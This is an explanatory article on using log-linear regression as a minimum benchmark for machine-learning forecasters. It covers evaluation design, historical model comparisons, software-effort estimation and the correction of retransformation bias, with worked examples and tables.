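# Log-linear regression as a minimum benchmark for machine-learning forecasters

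## What a benchmark model is and why it is fitted first

A benchmark model, or baseline, is a simple forecasting model whose error a more complex model must beat to be credited with skill. The benchmark may just repeat the last observed value, or it may be a log-linear regression, which is a linear regression whose outcome is the logarithm of the quantity of interest. Today the complex model is usually a neural network or another machine-learning model. Fifty years ago it was a system of economic equations, and forecasters had much the same arguments about it.

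Machine-learning researchers also use the word "benchmark" for a test suite, a fixed collection of datasets and rules for scoring many models. The 100,000 time series in the 2018 M4 forecasting competition were part of a test suite, while the rule "repeat the last value", which the organizers ran on those series for comparison, is a benchmark model. The distinction matters because a model can rank first on a test suite even when no respectable benchmark model has been scored on it.

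### Measuring a forecast's error

Every forecast has an origin, the date the forecaster makes it, and a horizon, how far ahead it applies. In *The future of forecasting competitions*, Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) point out that "short-term" means up to 24 hours ahead for hourly series but one to three months ahead for monthly series. Comparisons need a stated horizon because the model that is more accurate one month ahead can be less accurate twelve months ahead.

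They also need out-of-sample error, which is error on data that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. Error on the fitting data is a poor substitute because a flexible model will overfit, meaning it fits chance patterns in its sample as readily as lasting ones. Linear regression can overfit too, as Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026) show in *EASYRESEARCH*, a paper on forecasting software for people who do not program. They generated 100 rows of pure noise with 500 candidate predictors and kept the ten that correlated best with the outcome. They then cross-validated a linear regression on those ten, repeatedly fitting it on some rows and scoring it on the rest. On average over ten draws, the regression appeared to explain 27% of the variance (an R² of 0.27). On new data its R² was −0.44, which is worse than always predicting the average. The cross-validated score was misleading because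 they had used every row to choose the predictors, including the rows later used for scoring.

Time series add the constraint that a model must not be fitted on data from after the forecast is made. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the forecaster goes back to a past date (the origin), fits the model on the data available by then, makes a forecast, moves the date forward and repeats. One origin is rarely enough. Electricity demand has daily, weekly and yearly cycles, so a test on one week in April is a poor guide to accuracy in January. M5, a 2020 contest on retail sales, scored forecasts over a single 28-day window, which Makridakis and colleagues count as a drawback.

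### Four meanings of "baseline"

Researchers use the word "benchmark" for at least four kinds of comparison. The simplest is with a trivial reference, usually the naive forecast, or persistence, which assumes that next month will equal this month, or that this December will equal last December. This forecast requires no estimation, and comparing a model with it shows whether the model has found anything usable in the data. Some contests list even weaker benchmarks, such as all zeros for grocery sales, which an entrant can beat without forecasting well. Of the seven contests on the data-science platform Kaggle that Makridakis and colleagues tabulated separately from M5, six listed a submission of all zeros among their benchmarks, and the other, on demand for baked goods, used a forecast of seven for everything.

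A minimum-performance model is more demanding. It is the ordinary model a competent analyst would fit in an afternoon, and its error is the most a serious entrant should accept. It is most often a log-linear regression. The 2017 Global Energy Forecasting Competition used a plain multiple linear regression for electricity load as its minimum-performance model. Beating such a model shows more than competence with the obvious inputs, but it does not show that the task needs a complex model, because a better simple method may exist.

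For that purpose, the comparison has to be with the strongest known simple method. Identifying that method takes work, and it changes as forecasting improves. Makridakis and colleagues suggest using the winners of earlier contests as benchmarks, whether or not they are simple. They also recommend plain averages of several good methods, which have long performed well.

The last kind of benchmark is a stripped-down version of the complex model itself, which isolates the effect of one component. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series*, Eefsen, Larsen and colleagues (2024) studied FITS, a small network that breaks a series into frequencies and passes them through a single linear layer. They also tested deeper variants with extra layers and nonlinear steps. The one-layer network is the natural baseline for these variants, because any difference in error is due to the added parts.

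A model can succeed in one of these comparisons and fail in another. A deep network can beat its own one-layer version by a wide margin while both lose to persistence. On a strongly seasonal series, a network can easily beat the forecast "same as last month", but a regression with a separate intercept for each month might have achieved the whole gain. The order of difficulty among the four can also vary between datasets. Eefsen and colleagues noticed in another group's published results that repeating the last value beat every trained model at short horizons on an exchange-rate dataset.

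Under the 2021 competition principles, organizers should include several benchmarks, covering both traditional and state-of-the-art methods suited to the task. Some of these should be methods whose performance is "considered a minimum for such a task", and organizers should specify the implementation of each benchmark in full. For a regression, that would cover the inputs, the period of data it is fitted to and how often its coefficients are re-estimated. Without those details, two teams can both report beating "linear regression" and mean quite different models. Makridakis and colleagues also want any gain in accuracy weighed against the extra computing and complexity it requires. Past contests met these standards unevenly. The academic ones included several serious statistical methods, while the Kaggle ones had only naive rules and dummy entries.

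### What the simple fit shows

Fitting the simple model before the complex one exposes faults in the data with little work, whereas a flexible network can absorb them without any visible sign. If a company's accounts switch from thousands of dollars to dollars halfway through, the logarithm of the series jumps by about 6.9 on that date, and the jump is hard to miss in a plot of the regression's errors. A coefficient with an absurd sign is a reason to check how that input was built. An implausibly small error is a reason to suspect data leakage, where information from the test period has reached the model. Hassanat and Altarawneh's software automatically checks for one kind of leakage by altering every value after the forecast origin and confirming that no forecast changes.

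The fit also gives a first estimate of how predictable the series is and how much error remains for a complex model to remove. Monthly carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa, for example, combine a steady rise with a regular yearly cycle. Hassanat and Altarawneh compared twelve models on them, forecasting twelve months ahead. They measured the mean absolute scaled error, where a score of 1 equals a naive rule's average error on the training data. The best model, a convolutional neural network, scored 0.365 in the comparison period, and ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, scored 0.375. The gap of 0.010 is much smaller than the variation between forecast origins, which was 0.251. In the final nine years, which they had held back, the network scored 0.368 and the seasonal naive rule scored 1.283.

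The network's error is about 70% lower than the naive rule's, but a linear model on past values achieves nearly all of that reduction. Anyone who compared the network only with the naive rule would miss this. The regression's remaining error is the most that any further model can eliminate, and the real room for improvement is smaller because part of that error is noise that no model can forecast. The regression alone is not enough to determine how large that part is.

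### Large economic models against small equations

Checks of this kind are older than machine learning. Armstrong (1978) reports in *Forecasting with Econometric Methods* that the economist Carl Christ found in 1951 that econometric forecasts beat a forecast of "no change" six times and lost four times. In the best-known case, Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, compared a model built by the Federal Reserve and two universities with simple time-series equations, which forecast a variable from its own past alone. According to Backhouse and Cherrier, the model began with some 65 to 70 equations for the behavior of households, firms and banks.

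Diebold (1997), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, calls Nelson's paper a classic among several studies of the early 1970s in which simple extrapolations often forecast as well as the large models. Armstrong goes further, reporting that extrapolation gave better forecasts in all but two of eight such studies (including Nelson's), even though the econometric models used data from the period they were forecasting. None of the eight claimed a statistically significant difference, so they are better evidence that the large models' complexity was unjustified than that the small equations were superior. The result still contradicted professional opinion, since 95% of the 21 experts Armstrong surveyed in late 1975 believed that econometric methods gave more accurate short-term forecasts.

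The small equations were ARIMA models, which combine a series' past values with past forecast errors. They became popular partly because they beat large economic models in comparisons like Nelson's. In *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, Makridakis and Hibon (1997) describe later tests on real data in which ARIMA models did worse on average than simple exponential smoothing, a weighted average that favors recent values. They also did worse, by a smaller amount, than the trivial reference, the last value adjusted for the season.

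### When the regression is the complex model

Exchange rates are the hardest test of the idea that a regression makes a suitable minimum. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, examined three leading theories, all of them special cases of one equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅B + a₆B\* + u

Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, m and y are the logarithms of the money supply and of real income, r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected inflation, B is the accumulated trade balance, and u is the error. Asterisks mark the foreign country. The equation is a log-linear regression, and it was the more sophisticated of the two models compared. The other was a random walk, whose changes are unpredictable, so its forecast for every horizon is today's rate.

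The study used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981. It made its first forecasts in November 1976, at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months, then repeatedly added a month of data, re-estimated every coefficient and forecast again. The regressions' information set, the data a model may use, also included the actual future values of money, income and the other inputs, which gave them a large advantage. In the main comparison, none of the models had a smaller root mean square error than the random walk at any horizon. The table below comes from a variant that replaced the money supplies with price levels. It compares the random walk with whichever of the three regressions did best in each case, a choice nobody could have made in advance.

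| Exchange rate | Random walk, 1 month | Best regression, 1 month | Random walk, 12 months | Best regression, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

*Root mean square error, approximately in percent.*

A few of the many other variants did slightly better than the random walk. One regression improved on it by 2 percent for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months, and one purely statistical model by 4.8 percent for the yen. But no variant beat it consistently across currencies and horizons. Meese and Rogoff were also clear that the random walk itself forecast poorly, with an error of 18 percent on the yen after a year.

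Persistence can beat a regression even when the series is not quite a random walk, because the regression's estimated coefficients contain errors. Suppose the logarithm of a series drifts back toward its average very slowly, so that each month's distance from the average is φ = 0.98 times the last, plus a shock with variance σ². Persistence wrongly sets φ to 1, which adds σ²(1 − φ)/(1 + φ), or about 1% of σ², to the expected squared error one month ahead. Estimating a slope and an intercept from n months adds roughly 2σ²/n to the regression's expected squared error. That approximation is crude this close to a random walk, but it implies that the regression needs about 198 months of data, or sixteen and a half years, to match persistence, while Meese and Rogoff's first regressions had 45 months.

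Estimation error does not fully explain their results. When they fixed the coefficients at values taken from economic theory, the regressions still failed at horizons under a year, which led them to suspect the theories as well. The cause hardly matters for choosing a benchmark. Persistence is the proper minimum on a series like this, because a log-linear regression that a neural network beats may itself be less accurate than persistence.

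Hassanat and Altarawneh encountered this problem with five artificial random walks, for which no forecast can beat repeating the last value except by luck. One procedure compared only machine-learning models, using cross-validation that ignored time order, and selected the best model for each series. All five selected models forecast later data less accurately than repeating the last value did. A rolling-origin comparison that included this naive rule selected it for four of the five series.

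Forecasters seldom know in advance whether a real series is a random walk or has a pattern a regression can use, and many series fall somewhere in between. *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* compared forecasts from 49 methods, including neural networks, on 215 monthly U.S. economic series from 1959 to 1996. The best single method overall was an autoregression, which regresses a series on its own past values, with a unit-root test run first. The test checks whether the series wanders like a random walk. If it does, the forecaster models its changes instead of its level.

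## The log-linear regression and how it is fitted

A log-linear regression assumes that the logarithm of the outcome equals a weighted sum of inputs plus an error:

log y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ + ε

The outcome y must be positive. The forecaster estimates the coefficients β from past data, and must either know the inputs x at the forecast origin or forecast them too. Taking exponentials of both sides turns the sum into a product, so adding one unit to x₁ multiplies y by exp(β₁). With natural logarithms, a small coefficient is close to the proportional change in y, so a coefficient of 0.05 means an increase of 5.1%. The approximation is poor for large coefficients, and a coefficient of 0.7 means an increase of 101%.

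### Forms of the model

The inputs determine what the model assumes about the series. If time is the only input, the equation is log y = a + bt + ε. The outcome then grows by the same percentage every period, exp(b) − 1, and doubles every log(2)/b periods. Trend lines for AI progress often have this form.

If the input is also logged, as in log y = a + b log x + ε, then b is an elasticity, which means that a 1% increase in x goes with a change of about b% in y, whatever the starting value of x. In the original units, leaving out the error, this is the power law y = exp(a) × xᵇ. With b = 1.1, doubling x multiplies y by 2.14. An equation can mix logged and unlogged inputs, as Meese and Rogoff's exchange-rate equation does.

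A forecaster can also regress the logarithm on its own past values, as in log yₜ = a + φ log yₜ₋₁ + ε. If φ = 1 and a = 0, this is persistence. If φ = 1 and a is positive, the forecast grows by a constant percentage from the last value, whereas a trend line pulls the forecast back to the line. If φ is between 0 and 1, the logarithm drifts back toward a long-run average. HAR, a standard regression for the volatility of asset prices, extends this form with averages over the past day, week and month. These inputs can be combined, so a benchmark for monthly sales might include a time trend, a separate intercept for each month and the logarithm of last month's sales.

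Log-linear regression models the mean of the logarithm, E[log Y | X] = βᵀX, while the closely related Poisson regression with a log link models the logarithm of the mean, log E[Y | X] = θᵀX (Capponi and Qu, 2025, *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*). The difference matters when the errors are more spread out for some values of X than for others. Suppose two shops of one type each sell 100 units, and two shops of another type sell 50 and 200. Log-linear regression estimates no difference between the types, because the mean of the logarithm is the same for both (50 × 200 = 100 × 100). Poisson regression estimates a difference of 25%, because average sales are 100 for the first type and 125 for the second.

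Software fits a Poisson regression by finding the coefficients θ that maximize Σ(yᵢθᵀxᵢ − exp(θᵀxᵢ)). The outcome y can be zero, and it need not be a count or follow a Poisson distribution. If the logarithm of the mean is linear in the inputs, the estimates approach the true coefficients as the data grow. Least squares on the logarithm of the outcome approaches them only when the spread of the errors does not depend on the inputs.

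Two other methods have confusingly similar names. Log-linear analysis of contingency tables models the logarithm of the expected count in each cell of a cross-tabulation, such as smoking by sex by age group. It is used to find which categories go together, and it need not treat any of them as an outcome to forecast. Logistic regression models the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome by making log(p/(1 − p)) linear in the inputs, which keeps p between 0 and 1.

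### A worked example

Suppose a company's yearly sales are 100, 130, 160, 220 and 270, in years t = 0 to 4. Their natural logarithms are 4.605, 4.868, 5.075, 5.394 and 5.598, with an average of 5.108, and the average of t is 2. Least squares chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors in the logarithms, and for a single input the answer is a short formula:

b = Σ(t − 2)(log y − 5.108) / Σ(t − 2)² = 2.513 / 10 ≈ 0.251

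a = 5.108 − 2 × 0.2513 ≈ 4.605

Sales therefore grow by exp(0.2513) − 1, or 28.6% a year, and double about every 2.8 years. For t = 5, the line gives a logarithm of 4.605 + 5 × 0.2513 = 5.862, so the sales forecast is exp(5.862), or about 351. This forecast estimates the median of next year's sales rather than the mean, which is known as the retransformation problem. With errors this small, the two differ by less than 0.1%.

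The naive forecast for t = 5 is 270. Least squares on the raw values gives the straight line 90 + 43t, which forecasts 305.

| t | Sales | Log-linear fit | Straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100.0 | 90 |
| 1 | 130 | 128.6 | 133 |
| 2 | 160 | 165.3 | 176 |
| 3 | 220 | 212.6 | 219 |
| 4 | 270 | 273.3 | 262 |
| 5 | to forecast | 351.3 | 305 |

The straight line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, as is typical when a line is fitted to a curve. It misses by 7.6 units on average, against 3.5 for the log-linear fit. Both fits used all five values, so both figures are in-sample errors. A forecaster at t = 3, with only the first four values, would have forecast 278 for t = 4 from the log-linear regression, 250 from the straight line and 220 from persistence. Sales were 270, so the errors are 8, 20 and 50. A real evaluation would repeat this from many forecast origins.

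A forecast from five points is quite uncertain even when they lie close to the line. If the errors in the logarithms are independent and normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval for t = 5 runs from about 307 to 402. The other forms of the model give similar forecasts here. Growing the last value at the average rate between the first and last years gives 346. A Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the mean instead of the mean of the logarithm, gives growth of 28.5% a year and a forecast of 351. The choice between the two makes little difference here because the errors are small.

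### Why it suits a minimum benchmark

In many forecasting problems, a cause changes the outcome by a percentage. A holiday might raise sales by 30%, which is more dollars in a large shop than in a small one. A regression on raw sales would need a different holiday effect for each size of shop, while a regression on the logarithm of sales needs only one holiday coefficient.

The forecasts also stay positive. If sales of a product being phased out are 100, 60, 35 and 20 in successive periods, a straight line fitted to them forecasts −12.5 for the next period, and a log-linear regression forecasts 12.

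Logarithms also stop a few large cases from dominating the fit. In a regression on raw values, missing a 5,000-month software project by 10% adds 10,000 times as much to the sum of squares as missing a 50-month project by 10%. On a log scale the two misses count equally. *Data Mining Techniques for Software Effort Estimation* (Dejaeger, Verbeke and colleagues, 2012) reports the effect of taking logarithms in nine collections of past software projects, where the outcome was effort, the working time a project took. Effort was heavily skewed by a few very large projects in each collection. Taking logarithms removed every outlier from two collections and left fewer than 7% of projects as outliers in six others, though 23% were still outliers in the last.

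They then compared 16 forecasting methods, counting variants, on the nine collections. Least squares on logarithms was the best overall on all three accuracy measures, and by median relative error it ranked first in seven of the nine collections. It was significantly better than two kinds of neural network, but not significantly better than several other methods, including one type of regression tree. The neural networks had little training data, since the largest collection contained only 1,160 projects. However, small samples are common in forecasting, and a log-linear regression can be hard to outperform on them.

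Lütkepohl and Xu (2012), in *The Role of the Log Transformation in Forecasting Economic Variables*, compared forecasts from original and logged series. They found that taking logarithms substantially improved forecasts where it made the variance stable, but could make them worse where it did not. A careful forecaster therefore checks whether a series' fluctuations grow in proportion to its level before choosing this benchmark.

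The model also has few coefficients, so it has less scope to overfit than a flexible network, and each coefficient has a plain meaning that an expert can check. The coefficients have a closed-form solution, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz, where X is the table of inputs, with a column of ones for the intercept, and z is the column of logged outcomes. Two people with the same data and inputs therefore get the same results, whereas a neural network's forecasts usually depend on random starting weights and on many settings. The calculation is fast enough to repeat at every origin of a long rolling-origin evaluation.

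### Zeros, ceilings, breaks and interactions

Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the model cannot be used for profits, which can be negative. It is also difficult to use for outcomes that are sometimes zero, such as patent counts and sales of slow-moving goods. The usual fix is to add one before taking the logarithm, but the results then depend on the units.

Suppose a stall earns nothing on half of its days and $50 on the other half. With no inputs, a regression on log(1 + y) predicts the average of log(1) and log(51), which converts back to $6.14. If the owner records the same takings in cents, the regression averages log(1) and log(5,001), and the forecast becomes 70 cents. The true average is $25, and a Poisson regression predicts that amount whether the takings are in dollars or cents.

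In *Logs with zeros?*, Chen and Roth (2022) prove a general version of this for studies that estimate the effect of a treatment, such as job training, on an outcome that can be zero. If the treatment changes the share of people with a zero, a researcher can obtain an effect of any size by choosing the units. Multiplying the outcome by a factor c changes the estimate by about log(c) times the change in the share above zero. If a program moves 10% of people from no earnings to some, switching from dollars to cents adds about 0.46 to its estimated effect, which many readers would take for 46 percentage points. Chen and Roth also replicated recent papers from the *American Economic Review* that used a similar transformation, the inverse hyperbolic sine. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than 100%. Although these are causal estimates, the same dependence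 on units affects any coefficient a forecaster fits to log(1 + y).

Choosing a different constant to add does not solve the problem. Mullahy and Norton point out in *Why Transform Y?* that theory seldom determines the constant, although its value greatly affects the estimates. To estimate effects in the original units, they recommend models without the transformation: Poisson regression, ordinary regression on the raw outcome, or a two-part model, which first predicts whether the outcome is zero and then how large it is if not.

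Even Poisson regression can be a weak benchmark when zeros are common and the variance is uneven. Capponi and Qu built a family of estimators that includes it and used cross-validation to choose among them. The choice is difficult because uneven variance is a reason to give more weight to cases with small expected values, but excess zeros make those cases misleading. In their tests on corporate data, the best estimator was close to Poisson for defaults but far from it for patents and credit ratings. The chosen estimator reduced out-of-sample root mean square error by as much as 90% relative to Poisson regression. A neural network may therefore beat Poisson regression on such data only because Poisson was a poor choice of estimator.

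Growth that approaches a ceiling is another problem, because a log-linear trend has no upper limit. If the sales in the worked example were thousands of subscribers in a town of 400,000 people, the forecast for t = 6 would be about 452,000. The forecaster can't see this problem from the five data points alone and has to know the size of the town. An S-shaped curve can represent the ceiling, but the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

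Trend lines also adapt slowly when growth changes. Suppose sales stay at 270 in year 5. Refitting the line to all six values still gives growth of 23.8% a year and a forecast of 379 for year 6, because four years of growth outweigh one year without it. Constant growth from the last value gives 329, and persistence gives 270. Dropping old data lets the line adapt faster but makes the slope noisier.

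Finally, a log-linear regression multiplies effects together, but it assumes that each percentage effect is the same for everyone. Suppose a new programming language adds 50% to the effort of inexperienced teams and nothing to that of experienced ones. A model with one coefficient for the language and one for experience will estimate the same language effect for both groups, somewhere between 0 and 50%. The analyst can fix this by adding the product of the two inputs as a third input, but has to think of doing so. Given enough data, tree-based models and neural networks can find such interactions without the analyst specifying them, which is one of the better reasons to expect them to outperform the regression.

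### The software-effort benchmark

Software cost estimation has argued about its minimum model for decades. According to Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, one source of the field's best-known model was a complaint in 1976 by a division manager at the engineering company TRW. Experts had agreed on software budgets of over $50 million, but none could explain why the figure was not $30 million or $100 million. Barry Boehm's answer was the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, published in 1981. The version of 2000, COCOMO II, estimates effort in months of 152 working hours:

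effort = 2.94 × (EM₁ × … × EM₁₇) × KLOC^(0.91 + 0.01 × (SF₁ + … + SF₅))

KLOC is the size of the program in thousands of lines of code. The 17 effort multipliers (EM) reflect conditions such as the analysts' ability and the required reliability, and each equals 1 for an ordinary project. The five scale factors (SF), such as the team's cohesion, change the exponent. For an ordinary project the exponent is about 1.10, so 100,000 lines take about 465 months of work, and doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2.14. Analysts of very low ability raise the effort by 42%.

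Taking logarithms turns this into a log-log equation with known coefficients. It also contains an interaction, because the scale factors multiply the logarithm of size. Boehm thought there were "too many nonlinear interactions in software development for a linear model" to work well. Whigham, Owen and MacDonell (2015), in *A Baseline Model for Software Effort Estimation*, replied that logarithms let a linear model represent multiplication. Researchers in the field were publishing contradictory rankings of neural networks, regressions and other methods, partly because they used different data splits and error measures. Whigham and his coauthors proposed one standard baseline, which in their view should:

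- be simple to describe, implement and interpret
- give the same result every time
- accept both numbers and categories as inputs
- offer some explanation of its predictions
- have no settings to tune
- come with public, working code
- generally beat a random guess or a forecast based only on the distribution of past outcomes.

Their candidate, the automatically transformed linear model (ATLM), computes the skewness of each numerical variable in the training data, including effort, with no transformation, with a logarithm and with a square root. It keeps the least skewed version, codes categories as 0/1 variables, fits a linear regression by least squares and converts the predictions back to the original units. It is therefore a log-linear regression whenever the logarithm makes effort least skewed. It deliberately omits steps a skilled analyst might add, such as examining the errors or selecting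 inputs. Whigham said in Communications of the ACM's *A New ‘model For Models’ in Software Development Effort Estimation* that it was "not necessarily a good model" but more like a qualifying time in athletics.

On the projects from Boehm's 1981 book, ATLM's errors averaged 44% of actual effort, against 279% for the best neural-network method in an earlier study. On two other collections, ATLM averaged 39% against 47% on one, and both methods averaged 73% on the other. The two studies split the data randomly in different ways, and Whigham and colleagues did not test the differences for significance. They prefer to measure accuracy by dividing the variance of the errors by the variance of actual effort. ATLM averaged 0.85 and 0.87 on the two other collections by this measure, only slightly better than the 1 that a constant forecast would score, so similar errors there are a modest result for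 both methods.

Sarro and Petrozziello (2018) proposed a rival baseline in *Linear Programming as a Baseline for Software Effort Estimation*. Their linear model, fitted by linear programming, was more accurate than ATLM in 17% of their experiments and more robust to the choice of data split in 44% of cases.

Menzies and colleagues compared newer methods with COCOMO II, keeping its constants from 2000. For each project in four collections, they predicted effort from the other projects and expressed the error as a percentage of the error from picking a past project's effort at random. Their main comparison included a regression tree, an estimate from the most similar past project, ATLM and a version of COCOMO II with its two main constants re-estimated on local data.

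| Method | NASA to 2010 (17 projects) | COCOMO to 2005 (93) | NASA to 1993 (92) | Boehm 1981 (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II | 34 | 13 | 15 | 3 |
| COCOMO II, locally re-estimated | 41 | 22 | 13 | 4 |
| Regression tree | 46 | 14 | 34 | 13 |
| Most similar project | 49 | 22 | 33 | 30 |
| ATLM | 90 | 94 | 53 | 75 |

*Median error as a percentage of the error from random guessing.*

No other method ranked significantly above COCOMO II in any collection, and two newer methods did no better in a separate comparison. The result for the 1981 projects deserves little weight because Boehm had calibrated the original model on 56 of those 63 projects, as Dejaeger and colleagues note. The other three collections did not overlap with the data used to set the 2000 constants. Boehm also coauthored the study, but three of its four collections are public, so others can repeat it on those.

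ATLM came last everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier results on the same 1981 projects. One likely reason is that Menzies and colleagues describe it as transforming only the inputs, whereas the original procedure also transforms effort. If their code matched their description, they tested a regression that predicts raw effort, without the advantages of a logged outcome. Dejaeger and colleagues found no significant difference between least squares on logarithms and the original COCOMO on either of the two collections where they could compare them.

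Sample size is another reason. With one of the 17 recent NASA projects held out, a regression on all 23 COCOMO inputs has 24 coefficients but only 16 projects to fit them, so least squares has no unique solution. COCOMO II doesn't have this problem because Boehm's group had already set its constants using 161 earlier projects. That additional data may explain much of its lead, and a log-linear benchmark could use the same information by adopting those constants or by estimating only one or two coefficients locally. Menzies and colleagues found that eight local projects were usually enough to re-estimate two constants without much loss of accuracy.

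The constants from 2000 still worked on projects finished up to a decade later, but all of those projects relied on human programmers. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, points out that COCOMO II has no input for the work of AI agents, whose cost depends on how much text they process as well as on the people who check their output. The same model can process as much as thirty times more text in one run of a task than in another. El-Ramly proposes a replacement formula but has not yet estimated its constants from real projects. Until someone does, a minimum benchmark for projects that use agents would have to be a regression fitted to recent projects, with agent use among its inputs.

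## From forecasts of the logarithm back to the original units

A log-linear regression forecasts a logarithm, but its users want forecasts in dollars, units sold or months of work. The simplest way to convert a forecast back to the original units, a step called retransformation, is to take its exponential. The choice of retransformation method mattered little in the earlier example of a company's yearly sales because the errors were small. With larger errors, it can change every forecast by a third or more, which is enough to change which model wins a comparison.

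### Why the exponential gives the median

Suppose a regression forecasts the logarithm of next month's sales as 4.605, which is the logarithm of 100, and actual sales are equally likely to be 300 units, three times the forecast, or 33, a third of it. On the log scale, the possible errors are 1.099 in either direction and average zero, but in the original units, average sales are 167. A shop that ordered 100 units every month would order 40% less than its customers wanted over the long run.

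More generally, log Y = μ + ε, where μ is the regression's forecast and ε is its error. If the errors are symmetric around zero, half of all outcomes have a logarithm below μ. Exponentiation preserves order, so the same half lie below exp(μ), which makes exp(μ) the median of Y. The mean of Y is above exp(μ) whenever the errors average zero and have any spread. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, and it holds because the exponential curve bends upward. An error of +1 raises the outcome by 172%, while an error of −1 lowers it by only 63%.

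For normal errors with standard deviation s, the size of the gap follows from one integral:

E[exp(ε)] = ∫ exp(ε) × exp(−ε²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dε

Completing the square turns the combined exponent, ε − ε²/2s², into s²/2 − (ε − s²)²/2s². The first term is a constant and comes out of the integral. What remains inside is a normal density centered on s², which integrates to 1. The mean of the outcome is therefore

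E[Y] = exp(μ) × exp(s²/2) = exp(μ + s²/2)

The forecaster estimates s² by dividing the sum of squared residuals by the number of observations minus the number of coefficients, then adds half of this estimate to the forecast of the logarithm before exponentiating.

| Standard deviation of log errors | Correction factor | Uncorrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.5% below the mean |
| 0.3 | 1.046 | 4% below |
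| 0.6 | 1.197 | 16% below |
| 1.0 | 1.649 | 39% below |
| 1.5 | 3.080 | 68% below |

A standard deviation of 0.6 means that about two thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of 1.8 of the median. For a standard deviation of 1.0, the factor is 2.7.

### Duan's smearing estimate

The correction exp(s²/2) assumes that the log errors are normally distributed, and it can be wrong for errors with the same spread but a different shape. Suppose the log error is −0.2 in 90% of cases and +1.8 in the other 10%, as might happen with a product that occasionally becomes a craze. These errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the normal formula gives a factor of 1.197. The true factor is 0.9 × exp(−0.2) + 0.1 × exp(1.8), or 1.342, so the corrected forecast is still 11% too low. If the signs are reversed, so that sales occasionally collapse, the true factor is 1.116 and the corrected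 forecast is 7% too high. In both cases the errors are asymmetric and their median is not zero, so the plain exponential of the log forecast isn't the median either.

Duan (1983) proposed replacing the formula with an average over the regression's own residuals e₁, …, eₙ:

forecast of the mean = exp(μ) × (1/n) Σ exp(eᵢ)

This is the smearing estimate. It requires no assumption about the shape of the errors, and with enough data it gives the right factor in both of the examples above. Duan called it a "low-premium insurance policy" against wrong distributional assumptions, meaning it loses little accuracy even when the errors are normal. In a test on medical spending, Duan, Manning and Morris (1983) fitted competing models on one part of the data and scored them on the rest. A model with this kind of factor had a lower mean squared forecast error than simpler ones, but it also matched the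 distribution of spending more closely, so the factor may explain only part of the improvement.

When log errors are normal, smearing is nearly as accurate as the normal correction even in small samples, but the mean is still hard to estimate. In a regression with only an intercept, the smearing forecast is exactly the sample average. With 20 observations and normal log errors of standard deviation 1, both the smearing forecast and the forecast with the normal correction miss the true mean by about 30% (root mean square). The uncorrected exponential misses it by 40%. One or two large residuals can dominate the smearing factor in a sample of this size.

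An overfitted model has smaller residuals on its training data than on new data, so some recent studies compute the factor from errors on data the model has not seen. For example, *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* (Appiah, Trindade and Rachev, 2026) uses the errors its models made at earlier forecast origins.

### When the spread depends on the inputs

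Both corrections multiply every forecast by the same number, which is wrong if some forecasts are more uncertain than others. If half of a chain's sales records come from small shops, whose log errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, and half from large shops, where it is 0.3, the right factors are 1.649 and 1.046. A single smearing factor would be about 1.347, making forecasts 18% too low for small shops and 29% too high for large ones. More data will not help, because a factor that is accurate on average is still wrong for every shop. *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) also warns about using one factor for all cases.

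Ai and Norton (2000), in *Standard errors for the retransformation problem with heteroscedasticity*, describe a remedy for normal errors whose variance differs between cases. The analyst fits the regression on logarithms, regresses its squared residuals on the inputs to predict the variance for each case, and adds half the predicted variance to the log forecast before exponentiating. A linear equation for the variance can produce negative values, so an exponential one is safer. If the errors are not normal either, the analyst can compute a separate smearing factor for each group of similar cases, if the groups are large enough.

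### Poisson regression avoids the step

The exponential of a Poisson regression's linear part is already a forecast of the mean, so the regression needs no correction. Its coefficients solve

Σ (yᵢ − exp(θᵀxᵢ)) xᵢ = 0

If the inputs include an intercept, one of these equations makes the fitted values add up to the actual total, so they cannot all be too low by the same percentage, like the 39% in the table, in the fitting data. *The Log of Gravity at 15* (Santos Silva and Tenreyro, 2021) recommends the method, under the name Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, because only its equation for the mean has to be right.

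*The Log of Gravity* (2006) tested this with simulated data. For each of four patterns of variance, the simulation drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 observations from a model whose two coefficients were both 1. Least squares on logarithms overestimated the first coefficient by an average of 0.21 when the variance of the outcome equaled its mean, and by 0.39 when the variance was constant. The average error of Poisson regression was never more than 0.007. On real trade data, in a model with separate intercepts for each exporter and importer, least squares on logarithms estimated the effect of distance on trade to be almost twice as large as Poisson regression did.

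Log regression did better than Poisson regression in one of the four patterns, where the spread of the log errors was the same everywhere. Both methods were right on average, but the Poisson estimates of the first coefficient varied nearly three times as much from sample to sample (a standard error of 0.091 against 0.032). Poisson regression gives a few very large outcomes more influence, which makes its estimates less precise when those outcomes are mostly noise. A forecaster with a small sample and evenly spread log errors may therefore do better with a log regression and a correction.

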